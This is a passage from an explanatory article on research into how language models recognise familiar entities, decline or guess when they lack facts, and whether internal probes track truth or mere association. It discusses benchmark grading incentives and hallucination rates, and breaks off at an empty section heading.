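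Ferrando and colleagues compared the attention effects with those of ten random latents in each model. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than the random ones in all 10 comparisons in each Gemma model and in 7 of 10 in Llama. The top unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than the random ones in 9 of 10 comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all 10 in Llama, but in only 1 of 10 in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B did so in 9 of 10, so different latents may have this effect in different models.

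When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering shifted the answer in the expected direction, but the known-entity latent had only a slight effect. The signal that strongly affected refusals in Gemma 2 2B had less influence on what the model said about its own knowledge.

### A separate signal of uncertainty

Recognising a name is not enough to predict whether an answer will be right, so Ferrando and colleagues ran a second search for latents linked to errors. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, and left out every question it declined to answer. They read the hidden state just before the answer began, when it can reflect the whole question as well as the name.

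The best latent separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary web text, it activates on passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It therefore seems to represent the general idea that something is unknown or undisclosed.

This signal is closer to what a user needs, because it could in principle differ between two questions about the same person. But the score combines errors about known entities with errors about unknown ones, so familiarity may still account for part of it. The test also excluded basketball players, because the model declined nearly all questions about them.

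### Misspelt names

In one of Ferrando and colleagues' examples, the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B, whereas "Michael Jordan" activates the known-entity latent. A person would probably read "Joordan" as a typing error and answer about Michael Jordan. If the unknown-entity latent led the model to decline, the model would fail to give facts it has stored.

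A model can often still recall a fact when the name in a question changes slightly. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* measured how consistent a model's answers are when a question uses a different form of the same name. They were most consistent for changes in punctuation, capital letters and accents, less consistent for typical errors such as misspellings, and least consistent for alternative names and abbreviations.

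*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a signal that is less sensitive to spelling. It describes "entity cells", small sets of neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that the model needs to recall facts about one entity. Suppressing an entity's cells impaired this recall. The same cells also responded when the entity's name contained typos, was given as an acronym or was written in another language, which suggests that they identify the entity rather than a particular string of letters.

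These findings come from different models, and "Michael Joordan" is a single example, so it doesn't give an error rate. They don't show whether one model can retrieve the right person's facts while its unknown-entity signal is active. Classifying "Joordan" as unfamiliar could also be correct, since the surname may belong to somebody else.

### Obscure people and invented ones

A model may have stored no more information about a real village football coach than about an invented person. A signal for whether a person exists should distinguish the two, but a familiarity signal should not.

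*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared famous, obscure and invented names in four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. It used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 plausible Polish inventions in each of four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each model received a one-sentence question in Polish about every name, such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?"

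Besides training probes, Brzezinka used measures that need no training. One of them starts from the activity $a_i$ of each neuron in an MLP layer at the last token of the question. It converts the activities into shares and adds up their squares:

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

The inverse participation ratio is high when a few neurons account for most of the activity. It is 0.01 if 100 neurons contribute equally and 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity. The hypothesis is that familiar names produce more concentrated activity. A second measure, the entropy of each neuron's share of the activity, also captures how widely the activity is spread.

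The better of the two measures separated famous from fabricated entities with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every domain and model. It also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. This second comparison contains no invented names, so odd spelling can't explain that result.

Obscure and fabricated athletes were much harder to tell apart, at 0.70 to 0.82. A score of 0.70 is weak evidence in a sample this small. The method picks the layer that scored best, and when Brzezinka randomly shuffled the labels of 84 entities, it still reached about 0.70 in one run out of twenty. The higher scores in the larger models could reflect faint knowledge of the obscure athletes or something unnatural about the invented names. Either way, the signal mainly tracks familiarity and does not reliably show whether a person exists.

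Confirming that a name is unfamiliar to a model requires checking its training data. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, did this with the Pythia models, whose training text is public. They replaced real names with invented ones of a similar background, such as an Australian-sounding name for the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper, and looked up samples of both in the training text. Depending on the type of question, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times.

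A probe on the hidden state at the end of the name separated familiar names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best just before the middle layers. It did worst on questions about where people were born or died, the category in which invented names most often turned out to exist in the training text. The models nevertheless preferred specific answers about invented people to safe general ones. The probe result ties the signal to actual exposure, but it compares only names that a model saw at least a hundred times or so with names it hardly saw at all.

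### Entities known only in part

Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities for which the model got exactly one attribute right, which made their two groups cleaner because one right answer could be a lucky guess. This is a sensible way to find a latent, but the resulting scores don't measure how the latent behaves on the discarded entities. It might switch on at some threshold, strengthen gradually or respond erratically, and all three patterns could produce the same separation score.

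The "known" group also includes entities the model only partly knows. A film counts as known even if the model gets only two of its six attributes right. The label also depends on how many attributes the model was asked about. If a model guessed each attribute correctly 15% of the time, it would get at least two of a film's six right in 22% of cases, but at least two of a player's three in only 6%.

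Familiarity with a name is least useful when the model has stored only some facts about the entity, because the model should answer some questions about it and decline others.

Brzezinka's follow-up to the Bielik study examined the range from famous names to invented ones. The data set has 1,200 real Polish entities, divided into ten equal groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 fabricated ones. Brzezinka trained a probe on the most popular groups and the fabricated names, then used it to score all the entities in twelve models. If familiarity is a matter of degree, the score should rise with page views among the real entities.

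In models trained heavily on Polish, the score tended to rise with an entity's page views. The rank correlation was 0.35 to 0.57 in four Bielik models and 0.28 to 0.36 in three models from another Polish family, PLLuM. In Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, it was at most 0.11. Those models separated real entities from fabricated ones, but their scores were almost the same for entities of very different popularity.

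Additional training on Polish text appears to be the cause. It raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 in the PLLuM model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.10 to 0.28 in the one built on Mistral-NeMo 12B. Size alone had little effect, as Qwen3's correlation rose only from 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.11 at 14 billion. The familiarity signal can therefore be graded, but how finely it distinguishes entities depends on the text the model was trained on.

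Spelling may partly explain why real and fabricated entities can be told apart. A simple classifier given only the letters of a name distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.79. The familiarity probe scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on the largest model of each family, so it picked up more than spelling, but the difference is smaller than its scores alone would suggest.

Even this design does not measure partial knowledge directly. Page views rank entities by popularity, and two equally popular writers may differ in which of their facts a model has stored. KEEN comes closer because it predicts the share of questions about a subject that a model will answer correctly, so it covers subjects about which the model knows only half the facts. But it gives each subject a single score, which does not show which questions the model will get right.

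### Familiar names and unreliable answers

The Bielik study also shows how much more often a model can recognise a name than answer accurately about the person. Brzezinka sampled five answers to the question about each of the 42 famous athletes and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, grade them. A strict standard required all five answers to be entirely correct, while a more lenient one allowed omissions but not invented achievements.

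| Model | Famous vs fabricated athletes (AUROC) | All five answers correct, strict | All five answers correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model recognised famous athletes almost perfectly, but by the strict standard it could not describe any of them without an error. In a typical mistake, it correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won. Errors like this are hard to catch with a familiarity signal, because the name is familiar to the model.

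Brzezinka found no signal that consistently separated right from wrong answers within the famous group. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 across the combinations of model and grading threshold with enough cases to compare, and the highest figure rests on nine athletes with errors and 33 without. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the five sampled answers disagree in meaning, worked better. It separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. However, that test covered all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, not just the hard cases.

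The study is small. Each comparison between two groups in a domain has 84 entities, and the accuracy results come from 42 athletes. One family of language models did all the grading. The strict grader also marked some answers wrong because they were cut off at the length limit, so 0 of 42 probably understates the smallest model's accuracy. But accuracy rises with model size under both grading standards, and the rise is too steep for these problems to explain.

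The flat familiarity scores are weaker evidence because telling Lewandowski from an invented athlete is so easy that even the smallest model has little room to improve. On the harder test in the follow-up, the correlation between familiarity and page views rose from 0.35 in the smallest Bielik model to 0.57 in the largest. Familiarity and reliability may therefore both grow with model size, with familiarity appearing in much smaller models.

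Familiarity and accuracy are related. When the follow-up sampled answers about entities at every level of popularity, Bielik 11B was correct 6% of the time for the least-viewed tenth of entities and 68% for the most-viewed tenth. A familiarity probe predicted which entities the model would mostly get wrong with an AUROC of 0.76. These findings are consistent with KEEN's. Familiarity is useful for predicting which subjects a model will do badly on, but poor for identifying which of its statements about a well-known subject are false.

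The Bielik models made almost no use of the signal themselves. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, they declined twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have made refusals less likely, but Gemma-4-12B, given the same instruction and questions, declined in all five samples for 7 of the famous athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 24 of the invented ones. In the follow-up, Gemma-4-12B also declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities, so familiarity was not the only factor in whether it answered.

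## From recognising a name to answering or declining

The Bielik models described invented athletes despite a strong familiarity signal, while Gemma-4-12B declined many of the same questions. Steering experiments show that a familiarity direction can affect refusals in Gemma, but they don't show most of the steps between recognising a name and declining. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced some of those steps in one of the company's models.

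### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made up of 30 million units called features, which are similar to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features strengthened or weakened others in producing the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by turning groups of features up or down in the original model.

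Their prompts include the name Michael Batkin, which the model does not recognise. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of him. The weights and the name were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the chat format and from what Anthropic had trained the model to do in it.

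The graph for the first word of the apology shows several influences at work:

1. Features for sports push the model to name a sport.
2. "Can't answer" features push it towards an apology. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate them, so declining is the default.
3. "Unfamiliar name" features add to the push to decline. The words "Michael" and "Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate these, so they also seem to be on by default whenever a name comes up.

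For Batkin, the push to decline is stronger, so the model doesn't answer. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate two further groups that the researchers call "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the can't-answer features, so the model answers "Basketball".

This circuit responds to familiar names. An unfamiliar name leaves the default in place, so the circuit does not need to detect that a fact is missing.

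The interventions mostly fit this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer and known-entity features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

### A familiar name and a wrong answer

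Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" when asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The paper is famous in Karpathy's field, but he did not co-write it. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

In Batson's case, none of the known-answer features were active. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model made up an answer, and the effect grew with the strength of the activation. In Karpathy's case, several of the features that had responded to Michael Jordan were already active, though more weakly, and were inhibiting the features that favour declining. When the researchers suppressed these active features strongly enough, the can't-answer features became more active and the model declined.

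Recognising Karpathy's name had therefore helped to switch off the default of declining to answer, although the model did not produce a paper he had written. A flag for a whole person can likewise be active when the model does not give a correct answer about that person. The researchers labelled a group of features "known answer", but in this case those features were active without a correct answer.

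Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a question whose answer the model did not know, but one wrong reply cannot establish that. The model may have stored the title of a real Karpathy paper but failed to retrieve it in response to this question, perhaps because the more famous ImageNet paper interfered. Either way, the model had no effective warning that its answer was wrong.

The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes. They call these cases existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how often. Their interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, although the circuit suggests that this should push it towards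 declining. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

The graphs may leave out part of the explanation because they take the model's attention patterns as given. Ferrando and colleagues found that familiarity with a name affects how strongly some attention heads attend to it. This effect, which the graphs cannot show, could be part of why a model declines or invents an answer.

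### A readable signal and few refusals

An informal study posted on a web forum tested how well a probe could detect unanswerable questions and how often the model declined to answer them. It used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 3,369 questions, just under a third of them unanswerable. At layer 15 of 32, a probe on the last token of the question distinguished unanswerable from answerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of question, so guessing gives 50%. The model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

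In the study, the model also declined 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), a slightly higher rate than for unanswerable ones. If we count each refusal as classifying a question as unanswerable, the model's balanced accuracy is 48.5%, about the same as random guessing.

However, these unanswerable questions do not test whether a model can tell that it lacks a fact. They are subjective, hypothetical, contradictory or about the future, so more training data or a longer prompt would generally not supply an answer. The answerable questions come from general knowledge benchmarks, and some surely require facts that an 8-billion-parameter model has not stored. Declining those would be the right response, but the study counts every such refusal as a mistake.

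The unanswerable questions have the opposite problem. A model can respond sensibly to a matter of opinion by describing several views, but the study would probably count that as a hallucination. A smaller language model labelled which responses were refusals, and the author checked 15 of the labels by hand. The two groups of questions also come from different sources, so the probe may have learned differences in wording or subject matter.

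Another result suggests that the probe's signal has little to do with declining. The author measured how far each question's hidden state lay towards the "unanswerable" side. On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lay about a third of a standard deviation further to that side than the ones it declined. If the signal controlled refusals, we would expect the reverse. The author did not steer the model along this direction, so the study cannot show whether the model uses the signal.

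The Bielik results are better evidence about missing facts because they concern people the models have stored little or nothing about. The Bielik models almost never declined to answer, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku, training connected a similar signal to a default of declining.

### How grading rewards a guess

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated base model must produce some falsehoods, but that result does not require a chat model to answer every question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only what those covered and replied "I don't know" to everything else. The paper then examines why models still guess after the additional training that turns them into chatbots.

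Its opening example is the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The paper attributes much of this behaviour to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Any chance of being right gives a guess a higher expected score than declining, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but its scoring guide may rank that below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

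Their remedy is to charge for errors and state the charge in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, because a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. Declining always scores zero, so answering is the better choice exactly when the model's confidence is above the threshold.

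Suppose a model has narrowed someone's birthplace down to four equally likely cities, so it has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. The table compares its expected score with those of models that have an 80% or 95% chance.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point ($t = 0.5$) | 3 points ($t = 0.75$) | 9 points ($t = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
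| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper lists the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but its formula gives 3. Without a penalty, all three models should answer. With a penalty of 3 points, the first should decline, and with a penalty of 9 points, only the third should answer.

The researchers want mainstream benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because separate hallucination tests have little effect if the scores developers compete on still reward guessing. They also argue that the threshold must be explicit, because otherwise cautious and bold models simply balance errors against omissions differently, and no single balance is best for every purpose. The same reasoning applies to models that can search the web, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

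The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only which behaviour earns the best score, not that benchmark scores caused any particular model to guess. Developers also train on other signals, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human preferences rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a partial counterexample to both explanations. Anthropic trained it to decline questions about unfamiliar people even though most benchmarks gave no credit for declining, so a developer can evidently override the incentive to guess.

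### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a benchmark that measures guessing directly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}.$$

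A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that half of its answers were wrong. The most recent results vary widely. The figures for the two OpenAI models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

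| Model | Developer | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

Lack of knowledge does not explain the high rates, since GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly in November than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. Awareness of the incentive problem evidently did not eliminate guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* described the problem more than a year before this model came out, and three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI when it was published.

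The benchmark also reports a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Together with the hallucination rate, it lets us work out roughly how often a model was right. If $a$ is the share of right answers, the share of wrong ones is $h(1-a)$, so

$$\text{net} = a - h(1-a), \qquad a = \frac{\text{net} + h}{1 + h}.$$

Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48. This gives the following approximate results:

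| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Which model did better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Opus leads by 65 points to 59 when there is no penalty. Carbon leads by 54 to 48 when each wrong answer loses one point, and by about 45 to 13 when it loses three. Carbon does better if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

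At least one prominent ranking now charges for guessing. The company's overall Intelligence Index, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to a low hallucination rate. Let $m$ be the share of questions that a model does not answer correctly. One extra guess on a question it would otherwise decline then raises its index score only if the chance of being right is greater than

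$$\frac{1}{2m + 1 - h}.$$

For a model with Carbon's record, that threshold is about 58%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon caught up with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index in September partly because it hallucinated less. Developers who want to rank highly on this index therefore have some reason to train their models to decline, even if many other benchmarks still reward guessing.

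### Why a low rate is not proof of self-knowledge

A model answers a question when its estimated chance of being right is above some threshold. The estimate reflects the model's self-knowledge, while developers set the threshold through training and instructions. The hallucination rate depends on both. A model that declined every question would score 0% even if it had no self-knowledge, and one trained to always give its best guess would score 100% even if it could tell exactly which facts it had stored.

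A model's policy on when to decline also affects its accuracy figure. Carbon may have declined some questions it would have answered correctly, so its 59% is a lower bound on what it could get right. Opus's 65% probably includes some lucky guesses. We therefore cannot tell from these figures which model is better at recognising its own errors. Opus might match Carbon if it declined the questions it was least sure about, or it might lack the information to identify them.

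The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 percentage points lower than that of Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis measured nearly the same accuracy for both models, 56% for the older and 55% for the newer, so the drop did not come from answering more questions correctly.

The 38-point fall in hallucination rate is also unlikely to have come from declining more questions at random. Gemini 3 Pro would then have lost at least a fifth of its right answers, and its accuracy would have dropped to 44% or lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost none. Unless its knowledge also improved enough to hide the loss, it must have declined mainly on questions it would have got wrong, which means it had a usable signal of what it did not know. We cannot tell from these scores whether Gemini 3 Pro already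 had that signal but did not use it, or whether Google's training created or sharpened it.

A more direct test would give one model the same questions with different stated penalties for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes comparing accuracy and error rates across the confidence thresholds these penalties set, and uses the term "behavioral calibration" for answering only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. If a stricter threshold removes a much larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, the model can tell them apart to some extent, even if it often guesses when no penalty is stated.

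## Recalling something versus recalling the truth

A model can use an internal signal to decline mainly the questions it would get wrong. That signal might track whether an answer is true, or only whether the answer draws on something the model has stored about the subject. The difference matters for errors such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, which is false but could draw on stored information about him.

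### Early evidence for a truth signal

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some internal notion of whether a sentence is true, because truth affects what comes next. "The sun orbits the Earth" may well be followed by a statement that this is a misconception from the past, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by text about the other planets.

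In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They ran each statement through a model and trained a small network to tell true from false using the hidden state at one layer. They tested the network on each topic after training it only on the other five. With OPT-6.7B, an early open model from Meta, accuracy at the best layer averaged 71%, ranging from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. With Llama 2 7B, the average reached 83%. Prompting OPT to judge the statements itself, with a few labelled examples, gave only 54%.

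For five of the topics, Azaria and Mitchell made false statements, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", by swapping in a value from another row of a table. Because they picked the other row at random, a model usually has little basis for associating the subject with the false value. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that the two aren't associated. The test contained few false statements like "Obama was born in Chicago", in which the name and the city are associated.

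Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to separate right from wrong answers that models had generated. The probes worked best at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions answered by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, a probe at those tokens reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for a probe at the end of the question and 0.75 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities.

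They also sampled 30 answers to each question and trained probes to detect particular types of error. Across four models, the probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for detecting when a model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for detecting when it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. These scores measure how well a probe recognises a type of error, not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. But they suggest that consistent errors, which are most likely to come from a stored association, give probes a weaker signal.

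### Probes outside their training data

A probe that detects a general representation of truth should work on kinds of statement that were not in its training data. Orgad and colleagues tested this across ten data sets. On a new data set, their probes rarely did better than the model's output probabilities. The probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as different kinds of factual question.

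Negation causes a more striking failure. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they got negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. We would expect this from a probe that detects whether a subject and a value go together, because "Paris is not in France" contains a matching pair and is false. Probes in the middle layers handled negation well.

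*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. These probes failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one. The model's hidden states therefore contain a direction that works across these data sets, but probes with narrower training don't find it.

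A high score on familiar data thus does not show what a probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concludes that researchers can settle this only by testing cases where the candidate explanations predict different results. In its experiments, probes trained on examples where a model had followed its instructions could not distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions called for, and the usual validation tests did not reveal the problem. For factual recall, the candidate explanations are that the probe measures truth and that it measures stored association. They predict different results when a stored association causes an error.

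### Sorting errors by their link to the subject

Cheang and colleagues built a test for such errors. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B a set of 12,293 prompts, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They chose these relations because each has one answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. Their example of Obama's birthplace is not part of the test.

They sorted the models' answers in four steps:

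1. Compare the answer with the one in Wikidata. If they match, the answer is correct.
2. If they don't match, run the prompt again while blocking attention to the tokens of the person's name, so that information about the person cannot reach the end of the prompt.
3. Measure how much the model's output probabilities change.
4. Compare this change with the average change for correct answers. If it is larger, the error is associated, meaning that it depends heavily on the name. Otherwise it is detached.

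Blocking the name "Barack Obama" should make "Chicago" much less likely, which would make that answer an associated error. Blocking "Brenda Johnston" may hardly change the probability of "Portland", in which case that answer would be a detached error.

The measure in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the distribution over next tokens before blocking, $Q$ the distribution afterwards and $M$ the average of the two, then

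$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

Measured in bits, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If only two completions are possible and blocking the name lowers the probability of one from 90% to 80%, the divergence is 0.014. A drop from 90% to 10% gives a divergence of 0.53.

Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 detached ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

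Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. Cheang and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, to compare the hidden states at the end of different prompts. In early layers, the similarity was about 0.9 within each of the three groups. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 within the correct answers and within the associated errors, because each hidden state now included information about its prompt's subject. It was still about 0.5 within the detached errors, because their hidden states mostly reflected the wording the prompts shared.

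### What detectors pick up

Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time. They used 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 of each for testing. They also tried two simpler detectors, the probability of the answer and the monthly page views of the person's Wikipedia article. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3-8B.

| What the detector uses | Detached errors | Associated errors |
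|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral-7B showed the same pattern: probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on detached errors and 0.57 to 0.63 on associated ones. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed did no better, scoring about 0.84 and 0.62.

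Page views require no access to the model, yet they separated detached errors from correct answers almost as well as the probes did. A probe that scores around 0.9 on such a test may therefore be detecting little more than how well known the person is. On associated errors, page views and answer probability were no better than guessing.

The kinds of answer a model gives also vary with the subject's popularity. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by page views. In the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were detached errors. In the most popular group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors rose from about 1% to 29% of all errors, so most errors were detached even in the most popular group.

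This affects how we should read any overall detection score. If a share $a$ of the errors in a test are associated, the AUROC of a given detector over the whole test is

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{assoc}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{det}},$$

where $A_{\text{assoc}}$ and $A_{\text{det}}$ are its scores on the two kinds of error. With the best scores in the table and Llama's 16% of associated errors, this gives

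$$0.16 \times 0.69 + 0.84 \times 0.93 \approx 0.89.$$

So a detector could reach 0.89 overall while doing poorly on one error in six. Its actual score would probably be lower, because the table's scores come from separate probes for each kind of error. When Cheang and colleagues trained one probe on a mixture, its score on detached errors dropped from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

### Training a model to refuse

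A developer could also train the model itself to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 prompts that had produced detached errors, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 prompts it had answered correctly, each paired with its original answer. They then tested it on 200 new prompts of each kind. The model refused 82% of the prompts that had led to detached errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

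The tuned model was therefore no more likely to refuse a prompt that had produced an associated error than one it had answered correctly. Even a version trained to refuse prompts that had led to associated errors refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind and 23.5% of those that had led to detached errors.

We can estimate the effect on questions about the most popular people by assuming the same refusal rates as for everyone else. Before tuning, 100 prompts produce 52 correct answers, 14 associated errors and 34 detached errors. After tuning on detached errors, about 37 correct answers, 10 associated errors and 6 detached errors remain. Accuracy on the questions the model still answers rises from 52% to 69%, but it gives 15 fewer correct answers. It also makes fewer errors overall, but the share that are associated errors, the kind that detectors miss, rises from 29% to about 62%.

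### How much the sorting proves

Part of the result follows from how Cheang and colleagues define the groups. They call an error associated if blocking attention to the name changes the output strongly, so it's unsurprising that attention to the name is similar in associated errors and correct answers. They acknowledge this, and they also ran tests whose results don't follow from the definition. Corrupting the hidden states of the name, or of the last token, affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways and had much less effect on detached errors.

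The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary because it is an average over correct answers, some of which must fall below it. Some errors in the detached group may therefore depend on the name as much as many correct answers do.

Cheang and colleagues attribute associated errors to spurious associations, but their test shows only that the name influenced the answer. A model that has stored a person's birth year but not the day could use the name to produce a partly correct date, which the grading would still mark wrong. A model that has stored nothing about a person can also use the name as a clue, for example by suggesting Polish first names for the father of someone with a Polish surname. Associated errors may therefore come from false links, partly stored facts or guesses based on the name.

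Another objection is that the probes still did better than chance on associated errors. The 95% confidence interval for the best one was 0.66 to 0.72, so Llama's hidden states contain some information about which of these answers are wrong. A larger training set or a different kind of probe might extract more of it. Cheang and colleagues' results support their claim that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, but don't rule out a weaker truth signal.

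Orgad and colleagues found evidence for such a signal. They used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. For some types of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points, including on questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. All 30 answers to a question concern the same subject, so the subject's popularity can't explain the improvement. The probe might still be picking the answer with the strongest link to the subject, but in these cases its choice often differed from the answer the model preferred.

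### Stronger patterns and larger models

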